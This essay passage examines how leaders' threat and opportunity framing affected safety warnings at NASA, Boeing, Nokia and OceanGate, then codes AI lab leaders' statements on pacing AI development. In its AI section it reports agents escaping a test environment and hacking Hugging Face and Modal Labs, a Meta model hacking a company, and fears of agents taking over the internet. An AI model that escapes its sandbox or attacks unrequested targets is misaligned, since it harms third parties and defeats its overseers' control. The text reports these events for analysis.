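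The newspapers' solution, a separate unit with its own frame, only partly suits a safety team. Separation might well help safety staff develop their own view of a model, seeing eight weeks of testing as a chance to improve it and not merely as a delay. But a separate safety team can't launch a safer Model K the way a newspaper's web venture could launch its own product, and at OpenAI the advisory group can only recommend that leadership wait. A team that expects serious harm and can't affect the release is in the position that König and colleagues associated with tight money and rigid routines. Giving it real authority over part of the schedule, such as the right to extend a test by two weeks, would probably strengthen its sense of control more than a more hopeful memo would.

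## What disaster investigations show about leaders' messages

A safety team that can only recommend a delay depends on whoever hears the recommendation to act on it. Field studies rarely follow a warning to that person, but disaster investigators can, because they read internal messages and question the people who overruled the warning. Official reports on NASA, Boeing and the submersible company OceanGate, and an interview study of Nokia, describe what leaders said was at stake, who objected, how far the objection got and what the organization did next.

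### Challenger and the promise of routine spaceflight

NASA presented the space shuttle as an opportunity. It advertised the shuttle as a way to make space operations "routine and economical", according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986). Flying more often would lower the cost of each flight, so NASA projected 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights in 1985 had already strained its staff and facilities. NASA's administrator listed safety among the program's main objectives, but the commission thought managers may have forgotten that the shuttle was still experimental because of past success and their own "well-nurtured image of the program".

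The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, and Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". The Rogers Commission found no reply to two further memos from Marshall engineers. Hot gas should never have reached the rings, but it eroded one on the second flight, in November 1981. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, responded to this and later damage by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

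They had some evidence for doing so. Engineers had calculated that a ring would lose at most 0.090 inches, and a test ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held. In April 1985, one ring lost 0.171 inches. NASA imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped flights until someone dealt with the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it six times in a row. The most senior shuttle officials didn't know the constraint existed.

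The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named this pattern the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from safety rules because nothing has yet gone wrong. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared it to Russian roulette and said that people lower their standards "because we got away with it last time".

Warnings also lost detail as they moved up to senior managers. After a cold launch in January 1985, an 18-page briefing said that low temperatures made gas more likely to leak past a sealing ring, though it called the condition acceptable. By the time the analysis reached the most senior review, it was a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature.

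On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. In a teleconference that evening, George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that waiting for 53°F might delay the launch until April. Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves, and Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later, Thiokol recommended launching.

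Lund explained to the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. But that night he felt he had to show that it wasn't, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

This reversal of the burden of proof is a kind of framing, even if nobody mentions threats or opportunities. Suppose the engineers had estimated a 10% chance of failure. That would be far too high to show that the launch was safe and far too low to show that it would fail, so the decision would depend on which of the two they had to show. Similarly, the unclear cyber result on Model K would stop the release if the chief executive asked "Can we show that this is safe?" but not if the question was "Can anyone show that this is dangerous?"

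The engineers had a stronger case than they realized. The managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had launched at a range of temperatures. Across all 24 flights, including the undamaged ones, rings suffered damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

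The warning stopped with Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, who told the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to pass it up, against his deputy's advice. Late that night, Reinartz and Mulloy told the shuttle program manager by phone that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but they didn't mention the seals. Mulloy later maintained that managers at his level had properly resolved the issue. The launch director said he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the warning. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

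The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". Vaughan's account is less about individual choices. As *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, competent people sincerely believed the launch was safe because their organization had for years given them information and ways of thinking that supported that belief. If Vaughan is right, punishing managers who knowingly trade safety for speed wouldn't have helped much, because these managers didn't think they were making that trade.

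### Columbia and the date on the screensaver

Seventeen years later, NASA's leaders were worried about losing political support. The International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA had to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. The test was whether it could launch a station section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. Senior managers told the board that there was no undue pressure, but the board found that the evidence supported the workforce, who said there was.

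This time the danger was insulating foam that kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank. The design rules prohibited any such debris, and NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles after the first flight in 1981. But the shuttles kept returning safely, and staff began to see foam damage as a repair job between flights. They also blurred the distinction between an "accepted risk", a known danger that the program had decided to tolerate, and "no safety-of-flight issue", which meant no danger to the crew or vehicle.

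If NASA managers called an event an "In-Flight Anomaly", somebody had to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the tank's bipod ramp and damaged a booster. Photo analysts recommended the anomaly label, which NASA had given to every previous foam loss from that area that it knew of. Managers called this one an "action" instead, and the deadline for explaining it slipped until after two more flights. The weaker label removed the requirement to prove the foam harmless before the next launch, so managers could go ahead without denying that it was dangerous.

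A slide at the review before the next flight included the argument that foam had never caused damage that endangered a shuttle in 112 flights. NASA's safety office put the chance of losing foam from the same area at 1% per flight, but the board later estimated about 10%. Over the ten flights that NASA needed to reach its Node 2 date, the chance of losing foam from that area at least once is about 10% at the first rate and about 65% at the second. Linda Ham, a senior manager who attended the review and didn't question the rationale at the time, later wrote that it "was lousy then and still is".

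*Columbia* launched on 16 January 2003, and the next day analysts saw that a large piece of foam had hit its left wing, but they couldn't see the damage. NASA staff made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, and the board counted eight further missed opportunities to discover the damage. A Defense Department representative had started to look for suitable equipment when Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the effort stopped. Engineers believed they had to show that the pictures were "mandatory", which was hard to do without knowing how bad the damage was.

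Most of Ham's questions about the foam concerned the next flight. The board concluded that the shuttle program worried mainly that the strike might threaten the schedule, not the vehicle. The strike therefore posed two threats, much like the unclear cyber result on Model K.

Engineers had themselves discounted or held back some of the warning before Ham could reject it. Their software had predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but they discounted this because the software usually overestimated damage. Its makers had tested it on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, while the engineers estimated this one at 1,200. They eventually agreed that the crew was not in danger, although many still wanted the pictures. Another engineer simulated a landing with two flat tires. He sent his favorable results to a wide audience but shared the worst one only with his managers and a few colleagues.

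*Columbia* broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Managers had assumed that nothing could be done even if the damage were found, but the board described a repair and a rescue that might have worked. Believing they have no control may discourage people from looking for a problem as well as from fixing it.

NASA had reacted very differently in 1988, when mission control asked the crew of the shuttle *Atlantis* to inspect it with a camera a day after debris hit it. The shuttle had lost a tile, and the commander thought the heat might have burned through if a thick aluminum plate hadn't happened to be underneath. By 2003 that near miss apparently had little influence. When the investigation began, NASA still told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that this "did not reflect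 reality".

### Boeing, Nokia and a rival's product

Boeing and Nokia faced ordinary competitive threats. When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing could design a new aircraft or modify its 737. According to Barkett and colleagues, it chose to modify the 737 because this was faster and cheaper, and because regulators could certify the result as a version of an existing plane, which would let airlines avoid costly simulator training. The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations, but Boeing gradually gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on one sensor, with each change judged acceptable.

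The US House transportation committee's final report (2020), which the Democratic majority's staff prepared, gives more detail on how Boeing handled objections. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of responding employees who did certification work on the regulator's behalf perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged its general manager to stop production because tired workers were making mistakes, but production continued. Pierson's warning wasn't about MCAS, so it is evidence of how Boeing treated warnings rather than of what caused the crashes.

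Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees, and FAA managers had overruled some of the agency's engineers. The FAA was outside Boeing and could have listened to a warning, but it depended heavily on the company it was supervising.

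Nokia's failure killed nobody, but it shows how a threat can keep warnings from reaching leaders. Timo Vuori and Quy Huy (2016) interviewed 76 managers, engineers and outside experts about why the company lost the smartphone market between 2005 and 2010. Senior managers, afraid of competitors and shareholders, pressed for faster results without fully revealing how serious the outside threat was. Middle managers, afraid of their bosses and colleagues, kept bad news to themselves. Senior managers then overestimated what Nokia's software could do and neglected long-term development. McEntire (2024) writes in *Dysmemic Pressure* that middle managers knew Nokia's operating system was failing and sent optimistic reports anyway.

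Leaders can create this pattern without giving a frightening speech. Nokia's leaders understated the competitive threat, but their fear reached the staff as pressure. A study that only coded their messages for threat words might have missed this. However, the interviews took place after the company's decline, and people may have overstated their fear because it excused their failure to speak up.

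McEntire explains such silence with a 1982 economic model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which one person knows the truth and another acts on the report. The more their interests differ, the less detail a believable report can contain. In a standard version, suppose a product's true readiness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a middle manager wants the boss to act as if it were 5 points higher. The boss can't trust an exact number, because the manager would inflate it. The most informative believable reports have only three levels, covering roughly 0–13, 13–47 and 47–100, so the top level includes products that are slightly less than half ready. If the manager wants to add 25 points or more, the reports contain no information.

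The model suggests why telling people to be honest may achieve little if reporting bad news still harms them. It fits some cases better than others. McEntire writes that NASA's engineers signed off on the *Challenger* launch, but Thiokol's engineers argued against it, and a manager signed the recommendation to launch.

### OceanGate and the case for innovation

OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in the *Titan*, a submersible with a hull made partly of carbon fiber. Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, presented the vessel as an innovation that existing rules hadn't caught up with. The company argued publicly that briefing outside certifiers would slow innovation. This opportunity frame made a missing safety check look like a sign of progress.

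David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, described his concerns about the hull and other parts in a written inspection report in January 2018. OceanGate fired him. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, the company sued him, and the two sides settled. After a dive in July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang, and sensors then showed a change in the hull. OceanGate kept diving. In June 2023 the *Titan* imploded, killing Rush and the four others aboard.

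The US Coast Guard concluded in its August 2025 report that the disaster was preventable. It blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and a workplace where the company used firings and threats of firing to discourage people from raising safety concerns. It described the slow government response to Lochridge's complaint as a missed opportunity to intervene. The OceanGate case comes closest to the popular idea of a reckless leader silencing an expert, but Rush boarded the submersible himself, so he presumably believed what he said about it.

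### What the failed warnings had in common

| Case | What leaders said was at stake | Who raised a warning | Where it stopped | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | Routine, cheap access to space | Thiokol's engineers | Thiokol's managers, then Marshall's | Launch in the cold |
| *Columbia* | Political support and a fixed date | Photo analysts and engineers | The mission's managers, and partly the engineers' own analysis | No pictures of the wing |
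| 737 MAX | Sales lost to Airbus | Engineers and a factory manager | Boeing's managers and the regulator's | Keep the design and the production rate |
| Nokia | Faster results, with the threat partly hidden | Few people, openly | Middle managers | Favor short-term products |
| *Titan* | Innovation that rules would slow | The director of marine operations | The chief executive | Keep diving |

Warnings failed under both frames, so replacing threatening language with hopeful language wouldn't by itself have made any of them effective. In each case, leaders had also made promises. NASA had promised frequent flights and later a date, Boeing had promised an aircraft that needed little new training, and OceanGate had sold trips to the *Titanic*. A promise may become people's reference point, and prospect theory would then predict that they take more risks to avoid a delay, even where the promise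 began as an opportunity. This is an interpretation, as investigators didn't measure anyone's reference point.

The person who could stop the work was usually also responsible for the schedule. Ham was managing *Columbia*'s flight while preparing for the next one, and Rush ran both the company and its dives. Someone in that position can discount a warning without being callous, because a warning about the seals or the foam is uncertain, while the consequences of a missed date are obvious and come sooner.

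The cases differ in how clearly people spoke up. Thiokol's engineers presented their objections openly, with charts, to the right organization. Lochridge put his concerns in writing. At Nokia, the bad news mostly stayed with middle managers, and at NASA in 2003, engineers asked for pictures but then largely talked themselves out of their worry. A campaign to encourage speaking up might have helped Nokia, but it would have done little to prevent the *Challenger* disaster, because the engineers there had already spoken up and been overruled.

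*Challenger* also fits poorly with threat-rigidity theory's prediction that control moves to the top under pressure. The Rogers Commission criticized Marshall's managers for tending to contain serious problems and resolve them internally, and the most senior officials made the final decision without knowing there had been an argument. A chief executive at an AI lab who has the last word on every release could be equally uninformed.

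### Four mechanisms at AI labs

Barkett and colleagues argue that the same organizational dynamics are already present at frontier AI labs. They identify four mechanisms, drawing on the *Challenger* disaster, the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had become used to handling small faults informally.

| Mechanism | In the earlier disasters | At AI labs, according to Barkett and colleagues |
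|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | At NASA, people who urged caution had to prove that the launch was unsafe | Competition makes safety work look like friction, and the burden of proof has moved in the same way |
| False assurance from prior success | Each flight that survived O-ring damage made the next approval easier | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as evidence that the next model is safe |
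| Structural secrecy | At Three Mile Island, safety information never reached people who could act on it | Safety, product and leadership teams work with different information and incentives |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing's employees did much of the regulator's work | Labs write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

"Structural secrecy" means that dividing work among departments and levels keeps information from people who need it, even if nobody is hiding it. For example, 18 pages on the O-rings were condensed to one.

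The most useful claim from disaster investigations is that an organization can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster, because the people carrying out the procedures gradually accept more risk. NASA held its reviews before the *Challenger* launch and passed the seals. If OpenAI's advisory group had approved Model J with an unresolved question about cyber risk, a similar question about Model K could seem already settled. Each new report would be complete, but the group would be accepting more doubt than before.

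Barkett and colleagues' evidence for normalization at AI labs is weaker than their confident wording suggests. Their evidence that the burden of proof has shifted is mostly theoretical writing about AI races, some of which predates current safety policies. They also point to safety researchers who have left labs and criticized them, but these departures are consistent with both normalization and ordinary disagreement about strategy. The case is stronger for oversight, because anyone can check the labs' own policies to see who makes the final decision.

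Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no "smoking gun" and that "consistency is not proof". They also note that engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is an anomaly. Another difference they list is that AI labs talk about catastrophic risk far more than NASA or Boeing did. They answer that awareness isn't enough while the structures stay the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

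They do propose a way to find out, which is for researchers to record whether labs revise their safety policies after new safety information or after competitive events. The first pattern would suggest learning and the second normalization. OpenAI might show both. It announced a rewrite after the Hugging Face breach, and its existing policy lets it adjust requirements in response to a rival's release.

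The test would be hard to score. A rival's launch can provide safety information, for example by showing that a feared kind of misuse doesn't occur. A lab may also loosen a rule because it has learned that a danger was smaller than it thought, and NASA's managers would have said they had learned this about foam.

To prevent drift now, Barkett and colleagues recommend that labs make each stage of a release depend on positive evidence of safety, give the power to halt to people outside the chain of command that wants to ship, and answer safety objections in writing. Thiokol's engineers would have benefited from the first two. A written answer might have helped mainly by forcing someone to explain why the engineers were wrong, instead of pointing out that they couldn't prove their case.

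### What disasters can and can't establish

Investigators study organizations that have had a disaster, so it is hard to know whether what they find there is unusual. Suppose 1,000 organizations do dangerous work and 10 of them have a disaster. Leaders push hard on the schedule at 9 of those 10, and also at 891 of the other 990. Almost every investigation would find schedule pressure, but the pressure would not help predict which organizations have disasters, because 90% of both groups had it.

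Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, so the pattern isn't peculiar to NASA. But nobody knows how many organizations felt the same pressure and came to no harm, and studies of normalization can't provide that number.

Hindsight also makes it harder to judge the managers fairly. An investigator knows which warning was right and can trace it back through the files, but managers at the time saw it among many others. Mulloy testified that his level handled many problems that never went any higher. Judging whether it was unreasonable to ignore the engineers would require knowing how often managers had overruled similar objections and turned out to be right. That count could be too high, because the near-miss experiments suggest that people count lucky escapes as successes.

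Barkett and colleagues answer that they chose their cases because studying normalization requires detailed internal documents, which organizations that haven't had a disaster keep private. They write that the cases "establish how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". That is a fair defense of a limited claim. *Challenger* shows that a good warning can fail even when everyone follows the procedure, but it can't show that a lab with the same four mechanisms is likely to have a disaster, or that a different message from its leaders would prevent one.

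Comparisons within a single organization are somewhat more informative, because much else stays the same. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, NASA called off that day's *Challenger* launch because of crosswinds. That evening, under the same schedule pressure, several of the same people agreed to launch despite the cold. NASA's launch rules covered wind but set no temperature limit for the seals, so the engineers had to persuade others to delay the launch. The launch director later testified that he would have expected the rules to include such a limit.

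This suggests that the chief executive's wording about Model K may matter less than a rule, set before anyone knows the release date, that an unclear cyber result stops the release. It doesn't prove that written limits work, since NASA launched even though the weather in the booster recovery area exceeded an advisory limit, and Mulloy had waived the O-ring constraint six times. The rule would help most if the people responsible for the release date couldn't waive it.

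## How leaders of AI labs describe what is at stake

Disaster investigators could compare what NASA's leaders announced with what its managers wrote to one another. For a similar comparison at AI labs, outsiders have essays, interviews and posts, along with some early emails that a lawsuit made public. These texts show which frames leaders use and how one message can contain several, but they can't prove that a leader's words changed a release decision.

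The features Gilbert coded at the newspapers (negative or positive, loss or gain, low or high control) can also be coded in AI leaders' statements, if the coder adds whether each statement concerns a competitive threat, a safety threat or an opportunity. Control is the hardest to code, because a chief executive may feel in full control of a budget but helpless about China. In this section, control means control over the outcome the speaker is discussing. The codes are judgments, and a second coder would probably change a few.

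### OpenAI's founding emails

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

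The email implies that people have very little control over whether AI is built but a good deal of control over who builds it first. Together, these beliefs turn a worry about the technology into a reason to develop it. The argument depends heavily on the claim that AI "almost definitely" can't be stopped. Someone who saw a 20% chance of stopping or slowing AI would have to ask whether a new competitor to Google would reduce that chance.

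Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* recalls that in public that year, Altman called superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This public statement was about safety, while the private one was mostly about a rival. The two are compatible, since nobody would think about stopping a technology they considered harmless, but a coder who had only one of them would misjudge what Altman thought was at stake.

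Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, though Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", according to emails that Fortune (2024) reported. Altman also wrote that Google's AI lab DeepMind was about to try to kill OpenAI by making everyone there "massive counteroffers", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

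By 2017 the founders also feared one another. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (AI that outperforms people). This fear is hard to code because the harm would fall on the public, as with a safety threat, but would result from somebody winning the race.

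The emails are a biased sample. OpenAI published some of them to answer Musk's accusations, and others became public as evidence in the case. They show that competitive threat was part of OpenAI's reasoning from the start, but not how often the founders discussed it compared with other topics.

### Uncertainty as a reason to spend

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument in September 2025. He said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that Meta would run a greater risk by building too slowly if superintelligence turned out to be possible (Fortune, 2025). He also thought it "quite possible" that AI was a financial bubble (Molla, *Zuckerberg*).

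Neither man claimed to know what would happen. They argued that because nobody knows, a company should prefer the less costly mistake. Suppose Meta wastes $200 billion if it builds fast and superintelligence doesn't arrive soon, and misses out on $1 trillion if it builds slowly and superintelligence does arrive. If p is the chance that it arrives soon, building fast is the better bet when:

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 200

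That holds whenever p is above about 17%. If missing out would cost $4 trillion, p only has to be above about 5%. So a leader can think a prediction is probably wrong and still spend as though it were right.

The logic is sound, but the answer depends on which mistakes the speaker counts. Pichai and Zuckerberg were talking about investment, where shareholders lose the money if the bet fails, whereas releasing a model can also hurt other people. Suppose that waiting eight weeks to finish testing Model K would cost the lab $1 billion, while releasing it now carries a 2% chance of doing $100 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the same reasoning favors finishing the test unless the lab ignores damage to other people.

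Uncertainty can also be a reason to prepare to slow AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI safety commentator Zvi Mowshowitz starts, like Zuckerberg, from the premise that we don't know what the future will bring. He concludes that companies and governments should now build the means to control the pace of AI development, because in many possible futures they will need them and it will be too late to start building them.

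Leaders disagree even about which spending mistake is worse. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive said the company could go bankrupt if he bought as much computing power as his own forecasts implied and the revenue came a year late. Alphabet and Meta could lose huge sums and survive on their advertising income. That difference fits Audia and Greve's finding that firms far from failure are freer to pursue a target, although Amodei's caution was about Anthropic's finances, not the danger of its models.

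### The calls to slow down in 2026

Until recently, leaders tended to write about their hopes and fears for AI in separate essays. Altman published optimistic essays in 2021 and 2024, and Amodei published his own, *Machines of Loving Grace*, weeks after the second. In January 2026 Amodei published a warning, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings.

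The tone changed quickly after 21 July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself against the new capabilities (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

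A week later, employees of several labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signers on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They described a safety threat and asked for more control over it. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

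Meta's leaders, by contrast, promoted optimism about AI. In a July advertising campaign, Meta accused competitors of promoting fear and told viewers to "call us optimists" (Axios, *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign*, 2026). In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a manifesto published on 10 August, Zuckerberg wrote that he couldn't understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) points out that the manifesto came days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

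But Zuckerberg still used the threat frame, warning that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models get ahead. He also told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he worried more about centralization, meaning one organization holding too much power, than about the specific risks that others discuss.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a group of agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

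Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, posted "Dario is right" within about an hour. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Less than seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had placed that need "at some point in the future". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

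Amodei also changed his mind about what a lab can learn by waiting. He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time. On that view, labs had reason to keep building until they had models worth studying. He now thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

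Under Amodei's plan, a competitive threat still limits how far labs can slow down. He wrote that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If American labs were eight months ahead, they could spend up to eight months on extra safety work, but a strong Chinese model could shorten that time without making anyone's AI safer. Zuckerberg suggests in his manifesto that leads may last only weeks, which would leave almost no time to slow down. They therefore disagree partly about the size of the lead, which outsiders can try to measure.

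Both Amodei and OpenAI went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and outside evaluators inside the labs, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and prove their safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observed that they didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

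### Ten statements, coded

| Date and speaker | Statement, in brief | Tone | Outcome | Control | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015, Altman (before OpenAI) | AI probably can't be stopped, so someone other than Google should be first | Negative | Loss | Low over whether, higher over who | Competitive threat |
| July 2024, Pichai (Google) | Investing too little is the bigger risk | Negative | Loss of a possible gain | High | Opportunity, worded as a loss |
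| Sept 2025, Zuckerberg (Meta) | Building too slowly is worse than wasting billions | Negative | Loss of a possible gain | High | Opportunity, worded as a loss |
| July 2026, Altman (OpenAI) | AI may need pacing so that society can protect itself | Negative | Loss | Moderate | Safety threat |
| Aug 2026, Zuckerberg (Meta) | Invention will be superintelligence's greatest contribution | Positive | Gain | High | Opportunity |
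| Aug 2026, Zuckerberg (Meta) | Slowing US releases by a month could let foreign models race ahead | Negative | Loss | Moderate | Competitive threat |
| Sept 2026, Amodei (Anthropic) | Labs must slow down, but by no more than their lead | Both | Both | Moderate, if others cooperate | Safety threat, limited by a competitive threat |
| Sept 2026, Musk (xAI) | "Dario is right" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Safety threat, by endorsement |
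| Nov 2026, Amodei (Anthropic) | Slow down but don't stop: AI has great benefits, rivals mustn't be first, and safe AI is possible | Both | Both | High | All three |
| Nov 2026, Altman and Brockman (OpenAI) | Keep building, within limits that labs share | Both | Both | Moderate, if others cooperate | Safety threat and opportunity |

These are prominent statements, not a random sample, so counting the rows wouldn't show how often leaders use each frame. A short endorsement like Musk's post reveals little, because Amodei's essay covered rogue agents, outside evaluators and competition with China, and Musk could have been agreeing with any of them.

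Pichai's and Zuckerberg's remarks about investment fit neither the threat frame nor the opportunity frame, because they combine a loss with a high degree of control. They resemble the "this is ours to win" message about Model K, which sounds positive but can encourage risk-taking.

### How one message joins the frames

In the November essay, Amodei rejects a halt to AI development for three reasons: AI has great benefits, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he believes people can build it safely. The first is a reason to build AI at all, the second is a reason Anthropic can't simply wait, and the third is a reply to people who think the project is too dangerous.

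The last reason matters most, because there is little point in beating a rival to a technology that nobody can control. Amodei accepts this, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe the technology could not be controlled. He attaches no test result or threshold to that condition in the passage, which offers reassurance but little new evidence to a reader who doubts that labs can control their models.

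Amodei also objects to comparing AI development to "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", because developers' choices affect the size of the risk. March and Shapira's managers similarly distinguished gambling from taking risks. Amodei is surely right that careful training and testing change the odds. But the George paper's point about the illusion of control applies here too, and a leader who sees risk mainly as something to manage may underestimate the part that nobody knows how to manage.

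In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds it frustrating that Amodei opens with AI's great potential and asserts, without arguing for it, that things will go well if everyone does their job. This may matter because people in the Oregon experiments who read about a technology's benefits tended to lower their estimates of its risks. Those texts didn't mention risks, though, and Amodei's essays discuss them at length, so the effect could be much smaller or absent.

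OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* combines the threat and opportunity frames even more closely. In it, Altman and Brockman describe their belief in human empowerment as "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on it. They call it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI, but also say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. An employee could cite the post to argue for releasing Model K or for holding it back.

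### Sincere warning, marketing or regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, thinks the labs want "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that the calls for a slowdown were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which had drawn attention to the issue. Sacks would rather hold AI companies liable for their products than make them seek approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin,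 2026).

His best argument is about fixed costs. In an invented example, complying with a law costs $20 million a year, which is 0.1% of revenue for a lab that earns $20 billion and all of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when users can download and modify them, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. People outside the right also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026) called Trump foolish for saying that no regulation was needed, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*.

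Some critics also suspect that the warnings are marketing, because calling a product dangerous suggests to customers that it is powerful. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype. Berkowitz suggests a more defensive motive, which is that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

Some evidence suggests that the leaders' warnings are sincere. Altman warned about superintelligence in 2015, before OpenAI existed. In September 2026 he said that OpenAI wouldn't go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI says it also paused training of its most capable models that month "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. The warnings also seem to annoy people a company would want on its side. Curi (2026), in *Washington's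 message to AI execs*, reported that the current AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability".

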